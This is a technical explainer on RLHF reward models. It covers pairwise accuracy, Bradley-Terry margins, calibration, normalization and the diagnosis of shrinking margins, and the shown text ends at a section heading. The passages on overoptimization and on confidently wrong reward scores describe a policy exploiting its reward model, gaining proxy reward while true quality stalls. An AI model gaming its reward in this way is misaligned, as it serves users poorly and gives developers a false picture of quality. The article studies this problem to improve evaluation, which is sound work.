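# When Reward Margins Shrink but Pairwise Accuracy Holds Steady

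## Reward models, preference margins and pairwise accuracy

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers train reward models on human judgements, then use the scores to train a second model, the policy, to write responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one of several training stages that now follow a language model's initial training on large amounts of text.

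A reward model matters most for the policy it produces, but training a policy is expensive, so developers usually check the reward model's pairwise accuracy first. This is how often it gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. Because accuracy depends only on which score is higher, the margin between the scores can shrink by nine-tenths without changing the accuracy. Whether a smaller margin makes the policy worse depends on where the scores come from and how developers use them.

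### How people compare two responses

Most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, so a labeller sees a prompt with two responses and picks one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a recent source. The labeller preferred the second answer. The resulting record contains the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response, but no absolute grade. As Lambert points out, both responses in a pair may be correct, or both wrong.

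Labellers can also say how strongly they prefer one response. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and others offer an eight-point scale that forces a choice. But the usual practice is to discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only which response the labeller chose. The reward model then has to learn indirectly how far apart the two scores should be, from patterns across thousands of pairs.

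Labellers also disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time (a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs), and they agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on their choices predicted the same labellers' preferences with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labellers outside the training group with 69.6%. An accuracy in the low seventies can therefore be close to the rate at which labellers agree with each other.

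### From comparisons to scores

The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each response a hidden strength and takes the probability that response *i* beats response *j* to be *i*'s share of the two strengths added together. If each strength is written as *e* raised to a score *r*, the formula simplifies to

P(*i* preferred to *j*) = σ(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

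The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When *i* is the response the labeller preferred and *j* the one they rejected, the difference inside the brackets is the margin. A margin of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 to 73%, 2 to 88% and 3 to 95%. A margin of −1 means the reward model ranked the pair wrongly and assigned the labeller's choice a probability of only 27%.

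To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model that already exists, remove its output layer and attach a small new one that produces a single number. Training then adjusts the weights so as to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing

loss = −log σ(margin),

averaged over all pairs. The loss is log 2, about 0.693, when the two responses score equally, and it approaches zero as the margin grows. At a margin of −1 it is 1.31. The pressure that one pair puts on its own margin is the slope of this curve, 1 − σ(margin): one half at a margin of 0, but less than 0.05 at a margin of 3. Training works hardest on pairs that the model ranks wrongly or nearly ties, and all but leaves alone those that it already separates widely.

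The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no probability, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written answers averaged zero. The size of a difference is meaningful, at least if the model fits well. If 73 of every 100 labellers would choose one response over another, the average loss on that pair is lowest at a margin of log(73/27), or about 1. A wider margin would overstate how much people agree, so a well-fitted model should produce a small margin on a contested pair.

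### Equal accuracy, unequal margins

Pairwise accuracy is the share of labelled pairs on which the margin is positive. The table shows invented scores from two reward models, Wide and Narrow, for the same five pairs.

| Pair | Wide: preferred | Wide: rejected | Wide: margin | Narrow: preferred | Narrow: rejected | Narrow: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
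| 2 | 1.2 | −0.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.3 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Both models rank four of the five pairs correctly, an accuracy of 80%, and both get pair 4 wrong. The average margin is 1.5 for Wide and 0.24 for Narrow. Wide has the lower loss overall, at about 0.36 against 0.60, but its loss on pair 4 is higher (1.24 against 0.91) because it misranks that pair by a larger margin. Narrow's margins are not simply Wide's scaled down, since pair 3 has Wide's largest margin and Narrow's smallest positive one.

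An accuracy figure also needs a description of the pairs it covers. On-policy pairs consist of responses sampled from the policy being trained, while off-policy pairs come from other models or a fixed dataset. (Lambert notes that practitioners also use "on-policy" loosely, for data from the same family of models.) Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained reward models on different mixtures of the two. The model trained only on on-policy pairs correctly ranked 66.0% of on-policy pairs and 63.0% of off-policy pairs. The model trained only on off-policy pairs correctly ranked 58.7% of on-policy pairs and 76.2% of off-policy pairs. Choosing between them by accuracy on a fixed benchmark alone would have favored the model that was worse at ranking the policy's own responses.

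### From scores to a policy

In policy-gradient training, the policy writes one or more responses to a prompt and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then makes responses with above-average scores more probable and the others less so, in the simplest versions in proportion to their distance from the average. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, is the best-known algorithm of this kind. Because the reward model is imperfect, developers rarely let it pull without restraint. They subtract a penalty for KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage. The quantity to maximize becomes

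average score − λ × KL(policy ‖ reference),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. According to Lambert, this is still the most popular restraint in 2026.

The policy that maximizes the formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e raised to (score / λ), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. This changes the odds between any two responses to a prompt by a factor of e^(gap / λ). With λ at 1, Wide's gap on pair 1 multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by 11, while Narrow's gap multiplies them by only 1.35. Cutting λ to one-eighth for Narrow would give it the same effect as Wide on pair 1 but too large an effect on pair 2, where Narrow's margin is a third of Wide's, so no single change to λ makes the two models equivalent. Real runs usually stop well short of this optimal policy. How quickly the policy moves towards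 it depends on the reward variance, which is the spread of scores across the policy's own responses to a prompt.

In best-of-n, which is simpler, the policy writes n responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the KL divergence of this procedure from the original policy as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000. The size of the gaps between the responses' scores doesn't affect which one is kept, so dividing every score by 100 leaves the same response on top. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model with perfect accuracy is always optimal for best-of-n.

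Rejection sampling, a related method, also fine-tunes the policy on the selected responses. Score gaps can then matter again, depending on how the developer selects those responses. Lambert works through an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Selecting the best response to each prompt gives one training example per prompt. Selecting the five highest-scoring responses overall gives two examples for one prompt and none for another, because responses are now compared across prompts.

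### Proxy and gold reward

The score used in training is a proxy reward. It stands in for the gold reward, which is how good the response really is according to the people the model should serve. Researchers need the gold reward to tell whether a policy has improved or has only learned to score higher on the proxy, but they can't observe it directly. Human raters could provide an estimate, but a precise one takes many ratings, especially when the effects are small and the researcher wants to measure them at dozens of points during training.

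Gao and colleagues avoided the expense of human raters by replacing them with a strong reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT work. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those pairs. They could then measure both the gold and proxy rewards of any policy at almost no cost. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still uses this design, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

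The drawback is that the gold model's scores count as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues state that their set-up cannot capture any mismatch between the labels and what people intend, and that reward models may share errors, which would make a proxy look more trustworthy than it is. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) uses a 32-billion-parameter gold model for creative writing that agrees with the votes of Reddit readers on 79% of held-out story pairs. Those stories had human authors, so the figure does not measure how well the model judges stories written by a heavily trained policy. The gold model also belongs to the same family as the proxies and the policies, and a limited check with a different judge was inconclusive.

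The labels in Gao and colleagues' experiments create a further problem for margins, because the response with the higher gold score always wins, however small its lead. Human labellers would split on the close pairs, and that disagreement would keep the margins on those pairs small in a Bradley-Terry fit. Without it, nothing in the labels limits how wide the margins should grow. The researchers knew that such labels distort the proxy's confidence and rescaled its scores afterwards. Aouad and colleagues also ran a version with noisy labels, in which the chance of preferring a response depends on its lead in gold reward. Margins from that version are a better guide to what human data would produce.

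### Three ways for a policy to suffer

When margins shrink and accuracy holds, the worry that the policy will get worse covers three different failures.

The policy may learn too slowly if the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write. Even when the ranking is correct, such small differences provide little signal for each update. Razin and colleagues built a reward model with perfect accuracy but small gaps between scores, and policies trained on it gained gold reward more slowly than policies trained on less accurate models.

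A policy may instead overoptimize the proxy reward, which keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls. High accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is weak protection against this. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on such a set than judges that answered immediately, but policies trained with them reached a lower peak gold-model rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The judges pick a winner without giving a score, so these results show the limits of accuracy but don't address margins. The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently.

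The reward model may also select poor data. Developers use its scores to choose which responses a policy should imitate and which pairs are clear enough to keep. A rule that keeps only pairs with a score gap of at least 1 would keep four of the five pairs in the table under Wide and none under Narrow.

The same change in margins can affect each use of a reward model differently. Suppose every margin shrinks by the same factor and the developer changes no other setting. Policy-gradient training may slow down. The KL penalty becomes stronger relative to the scores and keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which could delay overoptimization. A filter that keeps only pairs with margins above a fixed threshold discards more data, while best-of-n selects the same responses as before.

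## What margins reveal that accuracy does not, and how to measure them

Pairwise accuracy does not measure the size of each margin, and neither accuracy nor margins measure how high a reward model's scores are overall for each prompt. A change in the scores can therefore leave accuracy, or both accuracy and margins, unchanged but still affect which responses a developer selects or how a policy learns.

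### Changes that leave accuracy alone

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a systematic way to sort such changes by finding which transformations of the rewards leave a given quantity the same. If two reward functions fit a dataset equally well, the ambiguity is harmless for any purpose in which both lead to the same result. The paper's proofs concern agents in fully specified environments, but the same method works for reward models.

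| Change to the scores | Pairwise accuracy | Margins | Best-of-n choice | Top 30% of responses across all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all scores by one positive number | same | change | same | same |
| Add one number to all scores | same | same | same | same |
| Add a different number for each prompt | same | same | same | can change |
| Multiply by a different positive number for each prompt | same | change | same | can change |
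| Pass all scores through one increasing curve | same | change unevenly | same | same |

A filter that keeps every response above a fixed score, rather than a fixed share of responses, can give a different result in all five cases.

Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to preserve the correct ranking, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would do. This is true for best-of-n, but policy-gradient training also uses the size of the gaps between rewards. Razin and colleagues built a counterexample, a perfectly accurate reward model from which the policy learns slowly. They multiplied the gold scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts, which did not change any ranking within a prompt.

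### Comparing responses to different prompts

Adding a separate constant to the scores for each prompt changes neither pairwise accuracy nor margins. If a reward model gives response *y* to prompt *x* the score *r*(*x*, *y*), and someone adds *c*(*x*), then *c*(*x*) cancels whenever two responses to the same prompt are compared. It also cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, so training on pairs does not determine its value. But it does not cancel when a developer compares responses to different prompts, such as when keeping the highest-scoring 30% of a large dataset.

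*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested how well six open reward models select helpful responses from a pool. The pool came from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and held 378 prompts with four responses each. Each model kept its top 30%, or 454 responses. The kept responses had average human ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model. Random selection would have averaged 2.83, and selection by the human ratings themselves 3.73.

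The researchers then generated twelve more responses to each prompt and subtracted their average score from the scores of the four candidates. This left every margin between candidates for the same prompt unchanged, but it replaced 23% to 50% of the kept responses and lowered the average rating of the kept set by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The newly kept responses had average ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for those they replaced. Some prompts in HelpSteer have better answers than others (about 26% of the variation in human ratings lies between prompts), and the subtraction removed what the reward models had learned about those differences. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, the same subtraction cut the share of kept answers that passed by 6 to 11 percentage points.

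Pairwise accuracy covers only a small part of the problem. Even with raw scores, the kept sets fell short of the best possible selection. Choosing the wrong number of responses from each prompt accounted for 0.36 to 0.48 rating points of the shortfall. Ranking responses wrongly within a prompt, which is the error pairwise accuracy measures, accounted for only 0.035 to 0.055.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained reward models to get the level right. They used human ratings as targets and a squared-error loss, which splits into two terms for each prompt:

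loss = (spread of the errors around their own mean) + (mean score − mean rating)²,

where an error is a response's score minus its rating. The first term concerns differences within the prompt and the second concerns its level. One version of the model trained on both terms. Another trained on both but with the mean ratings shuffled among prompts, and another left the second term out. Each version had 5,239 training prompts and five random seeds, at two model sizes.

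On 1,123 new prompts, the version without the level term had the highest pairwise accuracy but selected worse responses than the version with correct means. At 1.7 billion parameters, its accuracy was 76.1% against 75.3%, but the responses it kept had an average rating 0.118 points lower (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160). At 0.6 billion parameters, its accuracy was 74.2% against 73.4%, and the average rating was 0.095 points lower. Shuffled means did about as badly as no means. The direction was the same for every seed, though a loss of about 0.1 points on a four-point range is modest. A preliminary trial fine-tuned policies on data filtered by the different versions and found no difference between the policies, so harm to a policy remains unproven.

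Figures that mix prompts can mislead in the opposite direction. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 grade four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The grades' correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 across all responses but only 0.27 within a prompt. Picking the top-graded response achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. Most of the agreement came from differences between prompts, which best-of-n doesn't use because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

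### Change of scale and change of shape

Suppose the margins of a reward model follow a normal distribution with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 1.5. Accuracy is the share of margins above zero, which depends only on the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation. Here the ratio is two-thirds, so accuracy is 75%. After retraining, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so the ratio and the accuracy are unchanged. This is a change of scale, since multiplying every old margin by 0.4 would produce the new distribution.

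Suppose a reward model ranks 75 of 100 pairs correctly, each with a margin of +2.0, and 25 wrongly, each with a margin of −0.5. After retraining, the correct margins have fallen to +0.2 and the wrong ones are still −0.5. Accuracy is 75% both times, but the average Bradley-Terry loss has risen from 0.34 to 0.69, almost the 0.693 of a model that scores every response the same. The errors are now larger relative to the correct margins, which changes the shape of the margin distribution, so no single multiplier can restore the old margins. Multiplying by 10 returns the correct ones to +2.0 but pushes the wrong ones to −5.0.

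The difference carries over to the policy. Before the margins shrank, with λ, the strength of the KL penalty, at 1, the optimal policy multiplied the odds of the better response by 7.4 on a correctly ranked pair. It now multiplies them by 1.2. On a misranked pair, it still multiplies the odds of the worse response by 1.6. Cutting λ to 0.1 restores the factor of 7.4 on the correctly ranked pair, but raises the factor on the misranked pair from 1.6 to 148.

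The loss that remains after the best possible rescaling separates the two cases. The raw loss doesn't separate them cleanly, because it also rises when only the scale changes. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) divides a classifier's loss into calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error is the part that the best remapping of the model's predicted probabilities would remove. Refinement error is the rest, and reflects how well the model distinguishes the classes. The paper estimates refinement error using temperature scaling, which multiplies all the model's log-odds by one number chosen to minimize the loss on held-out data. The paper studies ordinary classifiers, but the method applies directly here because a Bradley-Terry margin is itself a log-odds.

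| | Normal margins, before | Normal margins, after | 100 pairs, before | 100 pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Average margin | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.38 | 0.03 |
| Loss | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Best multiplier | 0.89 | 2.22 | 1.42 | 0.54 |
| Loss after rescaling | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy on the half of pairs with the widest gaps | 87% | 87% | 100% | 50% |

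Rescaling removes the whole effect of retraining on the normal margins but almost none of it on the 100 pairs. The measure in the last row needs no rescaling. It is the model's accuracy on the half of the pairs with the wider gaps, regardless of which response is ahead. In the 100-pair example, the retrained model's widest gaps are all errors.

If margins are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation *s*, the best multiplier is 2μ/*s*². The normal curve is e^(2μ*m*/*s*²) times as high at +*m* as at −*m*, so those are the true odds that the model has ranked a pair with a gap of *m* correctly. The Bradley-Terry formula gives odds of e^*m*, and multiplying the margins by 2μ/*s*² makes the two agree. The multiplier is 0.89 before retraining and 2.22 after, so the original model was slightly overconfident and the retrained one is underconfident. At a gap of 0.4, the retrained model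 is right 71% of the time, but the Bradley-Terry formula gives 60%. Smaller margins are not in themselves better or worse calibrated.

### Freezing the pairs and the scoring set-up

A comparison between two reward models, or two versions of one, should use the same list of pairs, with the same prompts, responses and labels, and the same scoring software. *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, an Interconnects post by the maintainers of a common tool for testing reward models, reports that changing only the number of texts the software processed at once moved a strong model's accuracy on 985 pairs from 76.4% to 77.6%, while its average margin stayed at about 2.6.

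A formatting error had the opposite effect. Reward models need their input in a particular chat template, the set of markers around the user's and the model's turns. One open model was built to score harmfulness, so it was a poor judge of these pairs. Using a wrong template shrank its average margin by almost half, from −0.16 to −0.09, and moved its accuracy only from 45% to 47%, although nothing was wrong with the model itself.

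The post suggests that models with small margins are more sensitive to such noise, but its logs offer little support for this. Over the same range of batch sizes, an older model with an average margin of 0.82 gained 1.0 percentage point of accuracy, and the strong model gained 1.1. Very small margins can be lost to rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values between 4 and 8 are about 0.03 apart, so scores of 4.50 and 4.51 come out equal. Scoring the frozen pairs in 32-bit precision avoids this problem.

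### Putting both models on one scale

Margins from two reward models can be compared only if they are in the same units. Razin and colleagues, for example, used the initial policy to generate ten responses to each of 500 prompts, then normalized each reward model by subtracting the mean of its 5,000 scores and dividing by their standard deviation. This method needs no labels, and it uses responses that the policy itself writes.

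Dividing margins by the standard deviation of pooled scores has a weakness, which is that this standard deviation includes differences between prompts, and those don't affect any margin. If the variance is 1 within prompts and 1 between them, the standard deviation is 1.41. If retraining raises the variance between prompts to 3, the standard deviation becomes 2, and every normalised margin shrinks by 29% even though the raw margins are unchanged. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski attribute 34% to 64% of the variance in their six models' scores to differences between prompts, on a dataset where the human ratings show almost no such differences.

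Dividing by the typical spread within a prompt avoids this. When Razin and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with this normalization, higher reward variance was still associated with faster growth in the proxy reward. Min–max scaling, which rescales each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, suits margins less well because two extreme responses set the units for all the others. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) uses it safely because its method then uses only which score is higher.

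The other approach refits the temperature, as in the table above. It puts both models' margins in units of log-odds, so a margin of 1 again means about 73% agreement. Gao and colleagues did this with soft labels, which give the probability that one response beats the other instead of naming a winner. If 73 of 100 labellers prefer a response, its soft label is 0.73. A majority vote would record the pair as a certain win, and a fit to many such votes would choose too large a multiplier. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026), a study of compact decision models, fits its temperatures to soft labels for the same reason. With only one labeller per pair, the individual choices still average out correctly, but the fit is noisier.

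Refitting is the better test of whether a reward model still distinguishes good responses from bad as well as before, because it compares the scores with human judgement. Dividing by the within-prompt spread is the fallback when labels are scarce. Either way, the report should also include the raw margins and the fitted multiplier, because λ and any score thresholds are in raw units. Both methods remove a change of scale from the comparison, but the change still affects the training run until someone adjusts for it.

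The pairs used to fit the multiplier should be separate from those used to test it, so the data is usually split in half. Each reward model should get one multiplier for all its pairs, because fitting each subset separately would erase the differences between subsets that the later steps are meant to detect.

### On-policy and off-policy pairs

On-policy and off-policy pairs need separate figures, since a reward model can do well on one kind and little better than chance on the other. When Razin and colleagues repeated their experiment with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the reward model trained only on other models' responses ranked 74.6% of off-policy pairs correctly but only 55.3% of on-policy pairs.

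Labelling on-policy pairs costs money because the policy's responses are new, but a developer can measure the reward gaps without labels. Razin and colleagues note that the reward variance for a prompt equals half the average squared gap between the rewards of two responses drawn independently from the policy. A developer can therefore sample two responses to each of several thousand prompts, score them with the old and new reward models, and compare the gaps. Labels are still needed to estimate how often each model scores the better response higher, but a smaller sample may be enough for that.

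These figures go out of date as the policy changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision models, warns that a calibration fitted on early checkpoints stops being valid as training shifts the distribution of scores.

### Reading the whole distribution

An average margin of 0.4 could come from margins that are all near 0.4, or from a few large margins among many near zero. Quantiles distinguish these cases, and the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles are usually enough. If only the reward scale has changed, all five shrink by the same factor.

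Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, plotted the margins of several reward models and described them by their mean, skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). They found that many margins were close to zero and a good number were negative. They took a higher mean as a sign of a more capable model, but this is doubtful when models use different scales, because scaling up a model's scores raises the mean without improving the model. Skewness and kurtosis do not depend on scale, but a few extreme pairs can dominate both, which is a reason to prefer quantiles.

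The cutoff for counting margins as near zero also needs to be set relative to their spread. In the example with normal margins, the share between −0.1 and +0.1 rises from 4% to 11% after retraining because of a change of units, not a loss of discrimination. With a cutoff of one-tenth of the standard deviation, the share is 6% both before and after retraining. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) similarly treats two rewards as equal when they differ by less than 10% of the spread within a batch.

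Exact ties should be counted separately because researchers handle them differently. Landesberg's judge used only about 20 distinct grades, and two-thirds of the pairs within a prompt tied. It agreed with the reference on 67.6% of the remaining pairs, but counting each tie as half a success lowered the figure to 55.2%. A judge can sometimes distinguish between responses that it grades equally. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare such responses directly, it chose correctly on 78.5% of the pairs for which the reference had a preference.

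Among negative margins, the size of the worst errors matters as much as their number. The 5th percentile after rescaling is a convenient summary, and the worst pairs are also worth reading. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early report from Anthropic, describes three cases in which a reward model was confidently wrong on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In each, the better response admitted ignorance and the worse one gave a polished answer with misleading content. A policy could learn to exploit such an error, even though it would barely change the accuracy figure.

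The loss on held-out pairs should be reported with these figures, both before and after rescaling. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that this loss is associated with resistance to overoptimization.

### Margins as confidence

If a margin reflects confidence, a reward model should be right more often when its margins are wide. A calibration curve tests this by grouping pairs by margin and plotting the share the model ranks correctly against the share the sigmoid function predicts. The model is underconfident where the curve is above the prediction and overconfident where it is below. Anthropic researchers plotted such a curve in 2022. A model trained only on helpfulness data followed the prediction very closely, while one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident. The researchers trusted this result only for responses similar to the training data.

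The usual summary of the curve is the expected calibration error, the average distance between predicted and actual accuracy, weighted by the number of pairs in each group. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports it for a reward model trained without preference pairs. The researchers took 186,000 responses from real conversations, inferred each user's satisfaction on a four-level scale from the user's next message, and trained the model to predict that level. Its scores run from 1 to 4.

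To turn margins into probabilities, they multiplied each margin by one constant, added another and applied the sigmoid function, fitting both constants on half of a benchmark. On the other half, the calibration error was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an established reward model. They also discarded pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.2. About half of the pairs remained, and accuracy on those was 87%, compared with 77% to 78% on the whole benchmark for the two sizes of their model. Rankings with larger margins were therefore more reliable, and a developer could send the pairs with smaller margins to a stronger model or a person.

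The 2.76% shows that accuracy rises with the gap roughly as a sigmoid predicts. It doesn't show whether the raw margins were the right size, because Peng and colleagues fitted the constants first. When margins have shrunk, how accuracy varies with the gap is more useful to know than whether the raw margins were the right size. If the new model is as accurate on the half of pairs with its widest gaps as the old model was on its own widest half, the gaps are as informative as before, but on a smaller scale.

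Calibration error has a weakness as a headline figure because it depends on how the researcher groups the pairs, and Berta and colleagues point out that estimates from groups are biased. It helps to use the same groups for both models and to base the main comparison on the loss before and after rescaling. Recalibrating hides overconfidence in the original scores, so it is good practice to plot the calibration curves from before and after. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) does this when it corrects open preference models by replacing each group's predicted probability with the observed one.

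### Splitting the pairs

Stable overall accuracy can combine gains on one kind of pair with losses on another. Three splits catch the commonest cases.

Strength of preference is the first thing to check, because close pairs should have small margins. In Landesberg's direct comparisons, GPT-5 was right on 66% of pairs with small differences in quality and 94% of pairs with large ones, so the mix of easy and hard pairs largely determines any overall figure. If margins have narrowed only where labellers disagree, the new model may fit better than the old one. Narrowing on pairs where nearly everyone agrees is harder to justify.

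To measure the effect of length, it is useful to separate pairs in which the preferred response is longer from pairs in which it is shorter. If a reward model comes to rely less on length, its margins will shrink in the first group and grow in the second, so the average margin over all pairs can rise or fall.

One calibration may not fit all topics. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, the same score can imply a different probability of quality for a coding question than for a creative-writing prompt, and a single fit misses this. Overconfidence on code and underconfidence on stories can cancel in a pooled curve. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* adds a separate temperature for each type of question with at least ten calibration examples, but notes that even this fails when two sources of the same type err in opposite directions. Separate temperatures make sense when a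 developer wants to use the probabilities, but diagnosis should keep the single multiplier so that differences between topics remain visible.

### Estimating the uncertainty

Pairs from the same prompt, such as those taken from one labeller's ranking, often share a response, so they are not independent. Landesberg, like Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, therefore bootstraps over prompts. This means drawing prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, recomputing every figure from all their pairs, and repeating the process a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. A comparison of two reward models should use the same prompts for both in each draw and refit the multiplier every time.

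The claim that accuracy has held steady also needs a confidence interval. With 1,000 prompts, one pair from each, and an accuracy of 75%, the 95% interval extends about 2.7 percentage points either way. Comparing the models on the same pairs narrows the interval, but a few hundred pairs are too few to rule out a real decline of a point or two.

Two reward models can have the same accuracy and still order many pairs differently. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained a reward model with the same settings, the two versions ordered 15% to 19% of pairs differently. If two equally accurate models disagree on 16% of labelled pairs, each is right on 8% where the other is wrong. Counting these reversals is worthwhile, as is training each version with several seeds where the budget allows. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used five seeds and resampled both seeds and prompts, so their intervals included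 the variation from each. Without repeated runs, a developer can't tell whether margins narrowed because of a new dataset or loss, or because of the seed.

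## Why margins shrink, and how to tell the causes apart

A reward model's output layer usually computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the response's representation, the vector that the underlying language model produces after processing the prompt and the response. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, start from this standard design. If *w* is the vector of weights and *h* a representation, any constant in the score cancels and

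margin = *w* · (*h*₁ − *h*₂) = ‖*w*‖ × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₂‖ × cos θ,

where *h*₁ belongs to the preferred response and *h*₂ to the rejected one, the bars denote length, and θ is the angle between the weights and the difference of the representations. A margin can shrink because the weights shrink, because the representations move closer together, or because their difference points less squarely along the weights. Pairwise accuracy depends only on the sign of the cosine, so all three can happen without changing the ranking of a single pair.

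Five causes are worth testing for: a smaller score scale, policy responses that have become closer in quality, responses with nearly the same representation, noisy or divided labels, and responses unlike the training data. A smaller scale and noisier labels change the reward model, so margins shrink when the new model rescores old pairs. Margins can shrink even under the old reward model if the pairs change because the policy's responses are closer in quality or unlike the training data. Nearly identical representations can result from a change in either the reward model or the pairs.

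Steady accuracy helps identify why margins shrank. If margins halve and the model stays calibrated, accuracy must fall. So if accuracy holds on the same pairs whose margins shrank, the calibration has changed, most likely because the reward scale has. This inference doesn't apply when accuracy comes from a fixed benchmark and margins come from the training run, as is often the case, because the two are measured on different pairs. It can also fail with majority-vote labels, because a reward model with a small margin on a contested pair can be well calibrated to individual labellers and still agree with the majority every time.

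### A smaller score scale

A lower learning rate, fewer training steps or heavier weight decay can each leave a reward model with smaller scores throughout. Some training losses are designed to do this. Label smoothing lowers the target for the preferred response from 100% to, for example, 90%, so the loss on a pair is lowest at a margin of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization penalizes extreme scores. When Xie and colleagues added it to the training of a 2-billion-parameter reward model, average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test set, was 72.23%, compared with 72.25% without it.

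Refitting the temperature on the old pairs tests whether the margins changed only in scale. A refit only partly accounts for the effect of label smoothing, because smoothing reduces the widest margins most. The length of the weight vector is easy to read from the saved model, but it isn't enough by itself, since the representations may have changed scale too.

It makes sense to check the software before the model, because a changed normalization step produces the same pattern as a changed model and takes minutes to rule out. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, treats normalization schemes and thresholds as part of the reward function and recommends versioning them with the model.

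### A policy whose responses are closer in quality

Early in training, a policy may write one good answer and one poor answer to the same prompt. Later, both may be good. Margins on newly sampled pairs should then shrink, while margins on saved pairs should stay the same.

Reward models give smaller gaps to pairs that people consider equal, but the gaps are still too large. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs and could declare a tie. Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, gave an average gap of 7.33 to pairs on which nobody rejected the majority's choice, and 3.48 to pairs that most labellers called ties. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, whose gaps convert to probabilities, gave the higher-scoring response an average probability of 84% where labellers agreed on a winner,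 and still 76% where most of them saw a tie. Margins should therefore narrow as the policy's responses become closer in quality, but by less than is justified.

Two responses may also be equally good because the policy has begun to repeat itself, so that both are near-copies of the same answer, which may be mediocre. Comparing the policy with an older checkpoint on the same prompts distinguishes this from real improvement. If the policy has improved, raters will prefer its responses to the older checkpoint's, even if they see little difference between two of its own. The raters should be people, or a judge independent of the reward model, in case the policy has learned to exploit the reward model.

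### Responses that the model represents almost alike

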